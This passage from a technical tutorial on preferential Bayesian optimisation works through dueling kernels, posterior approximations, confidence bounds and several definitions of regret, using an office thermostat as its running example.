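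Using the wrong link function does little harm here when each pair has plenty of data. Fitting a logistic curve to answers with Gaussian noise slightly distorts the utility gaps, but the setting that wins more than half the time still gets the higher utility. With few answers, the model must infer most pairs from others, and the distortion could reverse the order of two settings with similar utilities.

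Finding the maximum can still take many comparisons. If the two best settings differ by 0.05 in utility, then under the logistic link the better one wins 51.2% of their duels, and it takes about 6,400 duels to put that rate two standard errors above one half. An optimiser limited to fifty duels has to choose between them without reliably knowing which is better, but choosing the worse one loses only 0.05 in utility, which is very little by the person's own standards.

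### A kernel for pairs

An optimiser with fifty duels has to use each answer to learn about pairs it has not shown. The kernel on single options determines the covariance between any two utility differences:

k_D((x₁,x₁'), (x₂,x₂')) = k(x₁,x₂) + k(x₁',x₂') − k(x₁,x₂') − k(x₁',x₂).

This is the dueling kernel. The tutorial credits Neil Houlsby and colleagues with deriving it in 2011, under the name "preference kernel".

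Under this formula, the variance of A against A is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, because the probability of preferring an option to itself is known to be 1/2. Swapping the options in a pair reverses the sign, so "A over B" and "B over A" are perfectly negatively correlated.

Take k(x,x) = 1 for each temperature, k(A,B) = k(B,C) = 0.6 and k(A,C) = 0.2, so that neighbouring settings are more alike. The dueling kernel between the pair (A,B) and each of the three pairs is:

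- (A,B) with itself: 1 + 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.8
- (A,B) with (A,C): 1 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.8
- (A,B) with (B,C): 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 1 = 0

An answer about A and B will therefore teach the model just as much about A and C, and nothing about B and C.

Pásztor and colleagues show that a utility f with RKHS norm at most B corresponds to a difference function h with the same norm under the dueling kernel. Learning from duels thus becomes ordinary yes-or-no prediction with pairs as inputs. Their proof has to account for the unknown constant, because adding a constant to f changes its norm. With the kernel above, the utilities 2, 1 and 0 have a norm of 2.04 and the utilities 1, 0 and −1 have a norm of 1.58, but both predict the same answers. Pásztor and colleagues therefore assume that the functions from which the kernel is built average to zero over the range, which rules out a constant.

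### Fitting the answers

Let y be 1 if the person picks x and 0 if they pick x'. The estimate h_t after t duels is the function that minimises

Σ [−y log μ(h(x,x')) − (1 − y) log(1 − μ(h(x,x')))] + (λ/2)‖h‖²,

where the sum runs over the duels so far. The sum is small when the function assigns high probability to the answers the person gave. The penalty is small when the function is simple, and λ sets the balance between the two. With λ = 1, the solution is also the peak of the posterior for a Gaussian process with kernel k_D.

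This looks like a search over infinitely many functions. A result called the representer theorem reduces it to a search over t numbers, because the minimiser always has the form

h_t(·) = θ₁ k_D(·, first duel) + … + θ_t k_D(·, duel t).

At the minimum, each coefficient θ equals (y − p)/λ, where y is the answer and p is the probability the fitted model assigns to y = 1. Answers to which the model assigns high probability therefore get coefficients near zero, and those to which it assigns low probability get coefficients that are large in magnitude.

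Suppose the occupant compares A with B once and picks A, with λ = 1. There is one coefficient, and h(A,B) = 0.8θ, so the condition becomes θ = 1 − μ(0.8θ). The solution is θ = 0.417, which gives:

| Pair | Fitted difference | Fitted probability | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.334 | 0.583 | 0.731 |
| A over C | 0.334 | 0.583 | 0.881 |
| B over C | 0 | 0.500 | 0.731 |

The estimates are conservative because one answer is weak evidence. C was not in a duel, but its estimated utility falls relative to A's because C is more similar to B than to A. It falls by exactly as much as B's, so the model still rates B and C equally.

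If the occupant next picks B over C, the probability of B over C also rises to 0.583, and the probability of A over C rises to 0.661. All the differences come from a single utility, so the difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. For the same reason, the model cannot represent a cycle. If the third answer is "C over A", all three fitted probabilities return to exactly 0.5.

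Reproducing these figures requires penalising the RKHS norm, which depends on the kernel values between duels as well as the coefficients. Pásztor and colleagues and Kayal and colleagues both write the penalty as the sum of the squared coefficients. Using that sum gives 0.569 instead of 0.583.

Earlier methods treated each 0 or 1 as a noisy measurement of the win probability and applied the standard regression formulas. Pásztor and colleagues compared this approach with a logistic estimator on a simpler problem, in which each query returned a simulated yes-or-no answer about a single option. Both methods used the same rule for choosing options. On the Ackley function, a standard test surface with many local peaks, the logistic estimator accumulated less regret than standard regression over 2,000 queries, averaged over 20 runs. The two methods computed the width of their uncertainty bands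 in much the same way, so the advantage probably came from the estimate.

An example in the tutorial shows how the kernel lets a model use comparisons between some options to predict preferences between others. Alice, an imaginary resident, has three favourite temperatures between 10 and 25 degrees, one each for exercising, working and relaxing, and always answers according to her utility. After 19 comparisons, none involving 18 degrees, the model could not predict whether she preferred 20 degrees to 18. After 40, it predicted with near certainty that she did, although she had never compared the two.

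### How uncertain is the estimate?

The optimiser also needs to know which differences remain uncertain. Pásztor and colleagues and Kayal and colleagues use the formula

σ_t²(z) = k_D(z,z) − k_D,t(z)ᵀ (K_D + λκI)⁻¹ k_D,t(z),

where z is a pair, k_D,t(z) lists the kernel values between z and the past duels, and K_D holds the kernel values among those duels. It is the variance formula for scores, with λκ in the place of the noise variance.

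With κ = 9.5, the single comparison of A and B reduces the variance of h(A,B) from 0.80 to 0.74 and that of h(A,C) from 1.60 to 1.54, but leaves that of h(B,C) at 0.80. A direct measurement of the difference between A and B with noise variance 1 would have reduced the variance of h(A,B) to 0.44. If κ were 22,000, the comparison would reduce the variance of h(A,B) by only 0.00003.

The formula is pessimistic by design. A duel between options with a gap u is about as informative as a direct measurement of the gap with noise variance 1/μ'(u), which is 4 for an even match. The formula uses the worst value, κ, for every duel, however close the options are. This lets us calculate the uncertainty before seeing any answers, but it discards much of the information from close duels.

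The Laplace approximation uses the curvature at each duel's estimated gap. In the example, it gives h(A,B) a variance of 0.67, while the exact value is 0.68.

### Approximating the posterior

The close agreement in that example depends on a noisy person. Consider someone far more decisive, whose answers follow the link Φ(h/0.1), so that a gap of only 0.1 produces the right answer 84% of the time. The kernel is the same as before, and the person picks A over B once. The exact posterior and two common approximations to it then look like this:

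| | Mean of h(A,B) | Standard deviation | Probability of "A" if asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Expectation propagation | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.73 |

The exact posterior is close to the right half of a bell curve, with its peak near zero and a long tail. Chu and Ghahramani's Laplace approximation, centred on that peak, underestimates the gap and assigns a quarter of its probability to B being better.

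Expectation propagation takes the answers one at a time and replaces each answer's S-shaped factor with a Gaussian factor, chosen to give the same mean and variance as the S-shaped factor would. It repeats this until the factors stop changing. With a single answer, as here, the mean and variance are exact. The predicted duel is still wrong, because the Gaussian extends below zero and the true posterior barely does.

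*Skew Gaussian Processes for Classification* (2020) shows the same contrast in a related yes-or-no prediction problem. The Laplace approximation placed too much probability on positive function values, and expectation propagation covered the true posterior better. In *Towards Practical Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Skew Gaussian Processes*, Takeno and colleagues (2023) checked both approximations against sampling in the preference setting and found that the predicted probabilities of duel outcomes can be inaccurate even under expectation propagation. Many rules for choosing the next duel depend on those probabilities.

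### The exact posterior

Benavoli and colleagues showed that the posterior has an exact known form under the Gaussian link. When a person chooses x over x', we learn that a noisy utility gap, f(x) − f(x') plus Gaussian noise, was positive. Before any answers arrive, the noisy gaps and the utilities have a joint Gaussian distribution. The posterior is that distribution restricted to the region where all the noisy gaps have the observed signs. This gives a skew Gaussian process, a generalisation of the Gaussian process that allows asymmetric distributions.

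The exact formula is hard to calculate. After fifty duels, it contains the probability that fifty correlated Gaussian variables are all positive, which has no simple expression. In practice, researchers draw samples from the posterior and average over them.

The tutorial uses linear elliptical slice sampling. This method starts from a set of utilities that satisfies all the constraints, draws a second set at random from the prior, and traces an ellipse through both. Because the constraints are linear, it can calculate exactly which parts of the ellipse satisfy them. It picks the next sample at random from those parts, so it never has to reject a sample. The tutorial drew 60,000 samples for Alice's temperatures.

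Takeno and colleagues instead use Gibbs sampling, which redraws one noisy gap at a time while holding the others fixed, and they found it about three times as fast. Once the noisy gaps are known, the ordinary Gaussian formulas give the utilities. Their shortcut, "hallucination believer", therefore saves computation by drawing one plausible set of noisy gaps and treating them as real measurements until the next answer arrives. The optimiser can then use the tools of standard Bayesian optimisation, but its utility estimates vary somewhat at random from one step to the next.

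Experiments are needed to show whether greater accuracy leads to better choices. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) found that skew processes did better than both Gaussian approximations in Bayesian optimisation and in active learning, where the model chooses which examples to learn from. The method's developers ran these tests, but the result fits the calculation above. The Laplace approximation misjudges uncertainty most when people answer consistently, as simulated people often do.

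Even so, the older approach is still used. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026) lists skew processes among the field's recent developments but leaves extending its own method to them for future work. The exact result also does not cover the logistic link, so users of the Bradley-Terry model still have to approximate or sample.

### A tree instead of a kernel

*DT-PBO* keeps the Laplace approximation but replaces the kernel with a decision tree, which assigns a single utility to all the options in a leaf. To score a possible split, such as "above or below 22 degrees", it counts the duels in which an option on the warm side beat one on the cool side, subtracts those that went the other way, and divides by the total number of duels. If the warm side wins six of ten duels, the cool side wins one, and the other three are between options on the same side, the score is 0.5. The tree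 uses the split with the largest absolute score, then repeats the process on each side.

The tree assigns the same utility to every option in a leaf, so it gives any two of them equal chances of being preferred, regardless of the person's earlier answers. It therefore misses small differences within a leaf that a smooth kernel could capture. However, it can represent abrupt changes in utility, which a smooth kernel tends to blur.

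The experiments reflect this trade-off. Simulated people answered 20 initial comparisons and 200 chosen by the methods on eight test functions, without noise. The tree came closer to the maximum than two Gaussian-process methods on three functions with many bumps or sharp changes, performed about as well on three others, and did worse on the two smoothest. It also ran 10 to 400 times faster. One Gaussian-process method used the Laplace approximation and the other a skew process, but they also chose comparisons by different rules, so the experiment cannot show which posterior was better.

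On real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the tree and a Gaussian process predicted held-out preferences almost equally well, with accuracies of 88.8% and 89.5%. If two models this different both fit a person's answers closely, the shape of the fitted utility between the options depends a good deal on which model is used.

### Ranges that hold for any utility

A posterior is trustworthy only if its prior is. A confidence set instead comes with a guarantee that, for any fixed f with RKHS norm at most B, the set contains f with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number such as 0.05. This guarantee must hold after every duel, because the optimiser keeps using its results to choose the next one.

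Xu and colleagues build their set from the likelihood, the probability that a candidate utility function assigns to all the answers so far. Among functions with norm at most B, they find the one with the highest likelihood and keep every function whose log-likelihood is within an allowance β₁ of that function's. The true function is unlikely to fit the answers much worse than the best-fitting one, so a large enough allowance keeps it in the set. The range for any gap then runs from its smallest to its largest value among the functions in the set.

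With B = 2 and an allowance of 1, the value Xu and colleagues use to illustrate the method, gaps between −0.78 and 1.79 remain possible after one answer of "A over B". A second identical answer narrows the range to between 0.08 and 1.79, which excludes every function under which B is at least as good as A. This exclusion is too hasty, since two equally good settings would produce two matching answers half the time.

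The allowance in their theorem is much larger. It grows roughly with the square root of the number of duels and also depends on the covering number, which is the number of functions needed to approximate every function within the norm bound to a given accuracy. The more complicated the possible utilities, the more likely it is that a wrong one will look good by chance.

Pásztor and colleagues instead put a band around the logistic estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all pairs and at all times,

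|μ(h_t(x,x')) − μ(h(x,x'))| ≤ β_t σ_t(x,x').

The multiplier β_t increases with B, with κ and with the maximum information gain, which measures how much one could learn about functions of this kind from t queries. Xu and colleagues also bound the error for each pair by a multiple of an uncertainty term, but they base that term on a kernel that adds the similarities of the two options and has no negative terms. The uncertainty term is therefore positive even for a duel between A and itself. They caution that it is not a posterior standard deviation, because nobody observes the value of a difference.

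Kayal and colleagues get a narrower band by restricting how duels are chosen. Their algorithm works in rounds, and within a round it picks pairs using only σ_t, which doesn't depend on the answers. An algorithm that reacts to every answer may keep returning to an option because of a lucky early win, and its guarantee must allow for that. Choosing pairs without using the round's answers avoids this, so the band's width no longer includes a factor that grows with the information gain. The narrower band leads directly to their better regret bound.

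The temperature example shows how much these guarantees cost. Suppose the occupant compares only A and B and picks A exactly 73.1% of the time, with B = 2, λ = 1, κ = 9.5 and δ = 0.05. The formulas give these numbers of duels before the optimiser can conclude that A is better:

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Duels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting wins, with a standard bound | One pair, with the number of duels fixed in advance | 35 |
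| Kayal and colleagues | One pair, with duels chosen independently of the answers | A little over 400 |
| Pásztor and colleagues | All pairs, at all times | More than 10,000 |
| Xu and colleagues | All utilities within the norm bound, at all times | More than 290,000 |

Repeating one duel is the least favourable case for the kernel methods, which are designed to share information among many options, and the broader guarantees cover more. But a building's occupant will not answer 10,000 questions about two temperatures. The theorems show how uncertainty shrinks as duels accumulate, but an optimiser limited to fifty duels needs much narrower ranges than they can justify.

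## How is regret defined when no value is ever observed?

Regret is the total shortfall a search accumulates by showing options worse than the best one. It is a measure for the analyst, who defines it using the true f. The algorithm never observes f, so it cannot calculate its own regret during or after the search.

Regret can't be observed directly in standard Bayesian optimisation either. It is the difference between f(x*), the value of the best option, and f(x_t), the value of the option tried at step t. A score gives a noisy measurement of f(x_t), but f(x*) remains unknown. In a duel, f(x_t) isn't measured at all, because the only observation is which of two options was preferred.

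The regret figures in papers therefore come from either theorems or simulations. A theorem can bound the regret for every f that meets its assumptions, so researchers don't need to know which f is the person's. In a simulation, researchers choose f themselves and can calculate the regret directly. They can't plot the true regret curve for a real office worker choosing a temperature, because they don't know that person's f.

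### Charging for both options

Pásztor and colleagues and Kayal and colleagues measure performance by dueling regret:

R_D(T) = Σ [P(x* beats x_t) + P(x* beats x_t') − 1]/2,

where the sum runs over the T duels and x_t and x_t' are the two options in duel t. The best option beats itself with probability one half, so a duel between two copies of it costs nothing. No duel can cost more than 1/2.

The idea goes back to Yue and colleagues, who wanted to track users' satisfaction without measuring it. They asked whether users would have preferred the best option to the ones they were given. If a crowd of people with the same preferences used the room, 73.1% would choose A over B, which is 23.1 percentage points more than the 50% expected if A were compared with itself.

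Utility regret instead adds up how much worse the options were:

R_U(T) = Σ [f(x*) − (f(x_t) + f(x_t'))/2].

Weak regret charges only for the better option in each pair:

R_W(T) = Σ [f(x*) − max(f(x_t), f(x_t'))].

Adding a constant to f changes none of these totals, so it doesn't matter here that the constant can't be determined from comparisons. The totals also don't depend on the person's answers, so a duel between B and C adds the same regret whichever setting the occupant picks.

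For that duel, the dueling regret is (0.731 + 0.881 − 1)/2 = 0.306, the utility regret is 2 − (1 + 0)/2 = 1.5, and the weak regret is 2 − 1 = 1. The full list for the three temperatures is:

| Duel | Dueling regret | Utility regret | Weak regret | Does the answer carry information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| (A,B) | 0.116 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| (A,C) | 0.190 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
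| (B,B) | 0.231 | 1 | 1 | No |
| (B,C) | 0.306 | 1.5 | 1 | Yes |
| (C,C) | 0.381 | 2 | 2 | No |

The duels (A,C) and (B,B) have the same utility regret, but (A,C) has the lower dueling regret. The two measures can also rank duels in opposite orders. A duel between two settings that are each 0.9 below the best has a utility regret of 0.9, which is lower than that of (A,C), but a dueling regret of 0.211, which is higher. Dueling regret is relatively low for a pair with one excellent option and one terrible one.

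### Why learning costs something

If there is a single best option, the only duel with zero dueling or utility regret is that option against itself, which gives the algorithm no information. Every informative duel therefore adds regret, whereas with scores the algorithm could learn more about the best option without adding any.

Yue and colleagues deal with this by having their algorithm explore until it has chosen a winner from a finite list, then compare that winner with itself in all the remaining duels. Regret stops growing if the algorithm chose A, but if it chose B, every further duel adds 0.231 to the dueling regret, and the mistake can't be detected from the answers because they remain fifty-fifty.

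The algorithm therefore has to explore long enough to make a wrong choice very unlikely. Yue and colleagues keep the probability of a wrong choice below 1/T. Over T = 1,000 duels, settling on B could add up to 231 to the regret, but since the probability of this is at most one in 1,000, it adds no more than 0.231 to the expected regret.

An algorithm can distinguish between good options without showing terrible ones. *Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits* (2021) describes this property for duels that return a noisy numerical difference instead of a choice. The algorithm can estimate the difference between two options without incurring more regret than it would by showing only the worse one. The same regret calculation applies when a duel returns only a choice. Comparing A with B has a utility regret of 0.5, half that of showing B twice, and does not require showing C.

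### When only the better option counts

Under weak regret, the conflict largely disappears, because a duel between A and B incurs no regret and still gives the algorithm information. *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* (Chen and Frazier, 2017) gives the example of a food delivery app that recommends restaurants. A customer who sees their favourite on the list can order from it, and is no worse off if the other suggestion is poor.

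They contrast this with interleaved search results, where both options should count towards regret because a poor second ranking method pushes good results off the page. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (Hilgendorf, 2018) states more generally that weak regret is appropriate when the worse option does not noticeably harm the pair.

Weak regret is never larger than utility regret, as Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, so any upper bound on utility regret also applies to weak regret. A bound on weak regret does not limit utility regret in the same way. An algorithm that shows A and C in every duel has no weak regret, but its utility regret grows by 1 each time, and it may not have identified A as the better of the two. With only two options, every algorithm that compares them has zero weak regret,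 including one that ignores the answers.

### Charging for one option

Xu and colleagues use a formula that appears to ignore half of each duel:

R(T) = Σ [f(x*) − f(x_t)].

This works because their algorithm always compares a new option with the previous one, so x_t' = x_{t−1}. Each option that appears as the reference has already been counted as the new option in the duel before. The only exceptions are at the ends of the sequence. The exact relationship is

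R_U(T) = R(T) + [f(x_T) − f(x_0)]/2,

where x_0 is the starting option. Suppose the search starts at C and then tries B, A and A. The duels are (B,C), (A,B) and (A,A), with a total utility regret of 1.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 2. The one-point formula gives 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, and the correction adds (2 − 0)/2 = 1. However long the search runs, the correction never exceeds half the largest gap in utility.

This shortcut fails for algorithms that choose the second option freely. If x_t is always A and x_t' is always C, the one-point regret is zero even though the person spends half their time in the worst setting. Xu and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier bound by Mehta and colleagues, which covered only one option in each duel.

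### The same word for different totals

The name "strong regret" usually means that both options contribute to the regret, but the formula varies. Yue and colleagues add the two probability gaps, so (B,C) has a regret of 0.612. *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (Sharma, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum but calls it "regret". Pásztor and colleagues, like Kayal and colleagues, use a formula that gives half as much.

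In Chen and Frazier's basic version, strong regret is 0 if both options in a duel are the best one and 1 otherwise, while weak regret is 0 if at least one of them is the best and 1 otherwise. If A is the best option, the duels (A,B) and (C,C) therefore have the same strong regret. This makes sense for a short list of distinct items, but on a continuous dial, a setting a hundredth of a degree from the best would have a regret of 1, the same as the worst setting.

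The meaning of the symbol κ also differs between papers. Here it is the largest value of 1/μ', which is 9.5 for the three temperatures. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, use it for the smallest slope of the link function, which would be 0.105 for the same range of gaps. Sharma and colleagues use it for the ratio of an upper limit on the slope to a lower one. A factor of κ in one paper may therefore express the same dependence as a factor of 1/κ in another.

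### Converting one regret into the other

Kayal and colleagues treat dueling regret and utility regret as equivalent up to constants. A short proof of the equivalence shows how large the constants are.

Take an option whose utility is g below the best. It contributes μ(g) − 1/2 to dueling regret and g to utility regret, in each case before averaging over the pair. Suppose no gap exceeds D. For positive gaps the logistic curve is concave, meaning that it gets flatter as the gap increases. It therefore lies above the straight line joining its values at 0 and D, and below its tangent at 0, which has slope 1/4. This gives

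m·g ≤ μ(g) − 1/2 ≤ g/4, where m = (μ(D) − 1/2)/D.

Averaging over the two options and adding up all the duels gives

m·R_U(T) ≤ R_D(T) ≤ R_U(T)/4.

For the three temperatures, D = 2 and m = 0.190. The pair (B,C) has a utility regret of 1.5, so its dueling regret must lie between 0.286 and 0.375. Its actual value is 0.306. The upper constant, 0.25, is about 1.3 times the lower constant, m. At D = 10, m falls to 0.05 and the ratio rises to 5.

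For bounded linear utilities, Saha and Gopalan (2020) proved in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* that dueling regret lies between R_U/(4e) and R_U/2, so their upper constant is about 5.4 times the lower. The argument above gives tighter limits for gaps up to 2 because it uses the exact chord and tangent of the curve.

Using the smallest slope of the curve instead of the chord would give a much looser bound. At a gap of 10 the slope is 0.000045, so the constants would differ by a factor of about 5,500 instead of 5. The curvature constant κ can make a utility gap very hard to estimate, but it has little effect on the conversion between the two kinds of regret. For large D, the conversion factor is roughly D/2, whereas κ grows exponentially with D.

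The same argument applies to the Gaussian link, with a different slope at zero. With a linear link, where the probability of winning is (1 + u)/2 for a utility difference u between −1 and 1, dueling regret is exactly half of utility regret.

Because the constants do not depend on T, if one kind of regret grows more slowly than the number of duels, so does the other. The average regret per duel then falls towards zero, a property that *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* calls "no regret". The name is misleading, because total regret can keep growing. For example, if the total is 10 after 100 duels and 20 after 400, the average has halved from 0.1 to 0.05.

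Constants that don't matter in a theorem can still change which of two algorithms ranks better. With utility gaps of up to 10, one algorithm could have lower dueling regret but higher utility regret than another, as long as their dueling regrets differed by less than a factor of 5.

### What gets lost for very bad options

Dueling regret levels off as options get worse. An option with a utility 5 below the best contributes 0.4933 before averaging, and one that is 10 below contributes 0.49995. Utility regret is twice as large for the second option. If the options were settings for a medical device, dueling regret could be nearly the same for an unpleasant setting and an intolerable one.

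Dueling regret levels off sooner when the person answers more consistently. Suppose a second occupant finds the three temperatures exactly as comfortable as the first but answers with a tenth of the noise. On the scale of the logistic model, this person's utilities are 20, 10 and 0. The dueling regret of (B,C) rises from 0.306 to almost 0.5, and by this measure B is now practically as bad as C. The utility regret rises from 1.5 to 15, although the room is no less comfortable.

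Both totals depend on the noise in the person's choices, so neither is an absolute measure of discomfort. This doesn't matter for comparing two algorithms on the same simulated person, but it makes regret hard to average across people or compare between studies.

The problem is mild when utilities stay within a narrow range. Sharma and colleagues measure regret in preference gaps over a continuous space and assume that no two utilities differ by more than 1. Over that range, the slope of the logistic curve falls only from 0.25 to 0.197, so regret in preference gaps is almost proportional to regret in utility.

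### The best compared with what?

All these formulas assume a single best option, x*. Suppose instead that the occupant's utilities for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0 in the morning and 0, 1 and 2 in the afternoon, with equally many duels in each half of the day. Every setting is then worth 1 on average, so showing B all day has no regret compared with the best fixed setting, but it loses 1 in every duel compared with showing A in the morning and C in the afternoon.

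Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026), in *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*, analyse objectives that change like this. They work with losses, which are to be made small, and measure regret directly in the losses at both points shown. In a duel between w and w' at step t, the regret is

[f_t(w) + f_t(w')]/2 − f_t(u_t),

where f_t is now the loss at that step and u_t is the point used as the benchmark. They add this up over the duels and take the expected value. Static regret uses the best fixed point as the benchmark, and dynamic regret allows the benchmark to move. Adaptive regret uses the best fixed point within any chosen stretch of time, so someone who looks only at the morning would see B lose 1 per duel to A.

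Measuring regret in losses avoids the levelling-off, but the algorithm still receives only one bit per duel, not the losses themselves. Lu and colleagues also assume that each loss is convex (bowl-shaped), but a comfort curve may not be.

The regret of a final recommendation also depends on the benchmark. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) studies rules that recommend an option according to the circumstances, such as the time of day. A rule's value is the average utility of the options it recommends, and its regret is how far that value falls below the value of the best permitted rule. If the analyst permits only fixed settings, recommending B all day has zero regret, even though a rule that depends on the time would do better. If the analyst also permits rules that depend on the time, the same recommendation has a regret of 1.

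### A limit on bad pairs along the way

A regret total also doesn't show when the losses occurred. Twenty duels with a utility regret of 1.5 each, followed by eighty with no regret, add up to 30, and so do a hundred duels with a regret of 0.3 each. But users who see twenty poor pairs at the start may leave before they reach the eighty good ones.

Deb and colleagues therefore add a constraint to the usual goal of low utility regret. They score each option by its probability of beating the best one available, which gives A, B and C scores of 0.5, 0.269 and 0.119. Suppose B is the trusted setting already in use. Each pair gets the score of its better option, and at every point in the search the total must be at least a fraction 1 − α of what B would have scored. With α = 0.2, the pairs must average at least 0.215. A duel between A and C scores 0.5, and the excess over 0.215 allows riskier pairs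 later.

The same rule would not work for utilities, because a percentage of a utility depends on the unknown additive constant. If A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the threshold of 80% of B's utility is 0.8, and C fails. Adding 100 to each utility raises the threshold to 80.8, so C passes, although the predicted choices are identical.

When the surplus runs out, Deb and colleagues pair B with an option that makes the comparison informative. Any pair containing B is safe by their definition, because only the better score counts. Showing B against itself would also be safe, but the algorithm would stop learning while it was still too uncertain to risk a pair without B.

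In the simulations, the constrained algorithms stayed within the limit in every round but had somewhat higher regret. The unconstrained versions broke the limit early in nearly every case. The constraint protects someone who can ignore the worse option, but it protects someone who has to experience both much less, because pairing B with an intolerable setting still satisfies it. It also requires knowing B's score, or at least bounds on it, in advance, and that score depends on the best option, which nobody has found yet.

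### Only the final answer

In a design study, the pairs shown along the way may not matter at all. The relevant measure is then simple regret,

f(x*) − f(x̂),

where x̂ is the option recommended at the end. Recommending B has a simple regret of 1, whether the search took five duels or five hundred.

Kayal and colleagues measure the final shortfall as a probability, P(x* beats x̂) − 1/2, and define sample complexity as the number of duels needed to reduce it to a chosen tolerance ε. At ε = 0.05, the best option would beat the recommended one at most 55% of the time, which corresponds to a utility gap of about 0.20. At ε = 0.01, the gap is about 0.04. The curve is almost straight at such small gaps, so the levelling-off that distorts dueling regret has no practical effect.

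The tolerance ε also determines what counts as success. Of the three temperatures, only A counts when ε is below 0.231, but B also counts when ε = 0.25.

Sample complexity counts every duel equally, whereas regret gives more weight to duels between poor options, so an algorithm that does well on one measure may do badly on the other. Yue and colleagues observe that the most efficient tournament methods for finding a maximum with noisy comparisons make too many comparisons involving items far from the best. This is acceptable if all comparisons count equally, but a drawback if someone has to experience the items.

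Low cumulative regret guarantees a reasonable recommendation. If we choose one of the T duels at random, then one of its two options by a coin flip, the expected simple regret is exactly R_U(T)/T, because utility regret sums the average gap of the two options in each duel. In the earlier search with duels (B,C), (A,B) and (A,A), the six options shown have gaps of 1, 2, 0, 1, 0 and 0, which average 2/3. Random selection is crude because it may return an early mistake, but it requires no model and no observed values.

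A good final recommendation does not imply low cumulative regret, because a search can show poor options throughout and still end with an excellent one. Xu and colleagues found a mild case of this when they compared methods on 30 functions drawn from a Gaussian process. qEUBO, which chooses pairs by the expected utility of the better option, made slightly better final recommendations than their main method but had more than 2.5 times the cumulative regret. Its rule does not count the quality of the worse option, which may partly explain the higher regret.

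### Choosing the final recommendation

With scores, an algorithm can return the option that scored best. The closest equivalent for duels is the option with the most wins, but wins depend on the opponents. Suppose A duels B five times and B duels C twenty times. On average A wins 3.7 duels and B wins 16, so B has more wins simply because it duelled C so often.

The usual solution is to fit the model to all the answers and return the option with the highest estimated utility. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, qEUBO returned the maximiser of the posterior mean. The method of González and colleagues returned the estimated Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other one with probability above one half. It has to be estimated because nobody observes the win probabilities. A third method returned the first option in its last proposed duel, which it may have chosen only to explore.

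Xu and colleagues also give a rule with a guarantee. At each step, their algorithm picks the x_t that some plausible utility function places furthest above the reference x_t'. Call this optimistic lead a, and let w be the most by which it can exceed the true lead of x_t. If the true f is among the plausible functions, then:

- the true lead of x* over x_t' is at most a
- the true lead of x_t over x_t' is at least a − w

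Subtracting gives f(x*) − f(x_t) ≤ w. The algorithm can calculate an upper limit on w without the values of f, so it returns the x_t from the duel where that limit is smallest. The uncertainty about a duel therefore gives an upper limit on simple regret, but only because the algorithm chose x_t optimistically. Uncertainty could be just as low for a duel between two bad settings chosen for another reason.

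In practice, Xu and colleagues got more accurate recommendations from a rule their proof does not cover than from the guaranteed one. They kept the same search but returned the maximiser of the simplest utility function that best fitted the answers, and the recommendations improved faster than qEUBO's. A plausible explanation is that the fitted function uses the direction of all the answers, whereas their worst-case limit uses only the uncertainty of individual duels.

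These results also show why comparing final recommendations can be misleading. Each method had its own search and reporting rules, so a poor final result might come from either the search or the reporting. After 30 steps, the method of Xu and colleagues had the lowest average simple regret on six of seven standard test functions, but the experiment did not apply the same reporting rule to every search.

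A method can rank first and still recommend a poor option. On Eggholder, one of those functions, the winning method had an average simple regret of 1.83, in units of the function's standard deviation. Under the logistic link, a gap of that size means the best option would beat the recommended one about 86% of the time.

Another approach is to keep a trusted candidate throughout the search. In each round, the algorithm of Sharma and colleagues compares options from every surviving region with one fixed reference, then chooses a new reference from the best region. If the duels run out partway through a round, it returns the reference from the last completed round, so a few early results from an unfinished round can't displace a candidate that has been through a full one.

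### Which measure for which use?

Someone adjusting an exoskeleton or a medical device has to experience both options in each duel, so both matter. The exoskeleton study therefore defines regret on the pair being compared. Utility regret is the safer choice when settings range from comfortable to harmful, because dueling regret hardly increases once a setting is clearly worse than the best one. Dangerous settings still need to be excluded in advance under either definition.

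Dueling regret has a natural meaning when many people each see one pair, as on a website. It approximates the extra share of them who would have preferred the best option. Weak regret suits cases where people can pick the better option and ignore the other. A designer comparing images on a screen loses little by looking at an ugly one, so simple regret or sample complexity is more relevant.

The thermostat falls between these cases, because the occupant experiences every setting tried in the search and then lives with the recommended one all winter. Suppose discomfort adds up over time, and each of fifty duels takes an hour, split equally between two settings. If the utility regret averages 1 per duel, the search adds 50 units of discomfort. A final setting with utility 0.1 below the best adds 100 units over 1,000 hours of winter. On these figures, the building manager should accept some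 uncomfortable duels if they lead to a better final choice, but the same search would not be worthwhile for a guest staying two nights.

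## Which two options should be compared next?

A rule designed for scores picks one option at a time, but a duel needs two, and the obvious ways to choose a pair fail. Pairing the two options with the highest estimated utilities gives almost the same option twice. The occupant might have to compare 21 degrees with 21.01, and the answer would be close to a coin toss. Another way is to choose the pair whose utility difference is most uncertain. If the search has stayed near the middle of the dial, that pair is the coldest and hottest settings, neither of which is likely to be the best.

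Expected improvement fails in a less obvious way. Suppose the office has used setting B for months, so its utility is well known. Only differences in utility matter, so we can fix B's at its true value of 1. The model's estimates are 0.8 for A and −0.5 for C, each with a standard deviation of 1 and independent errors. The occupant has hardly tried A, and its true utility is 2.

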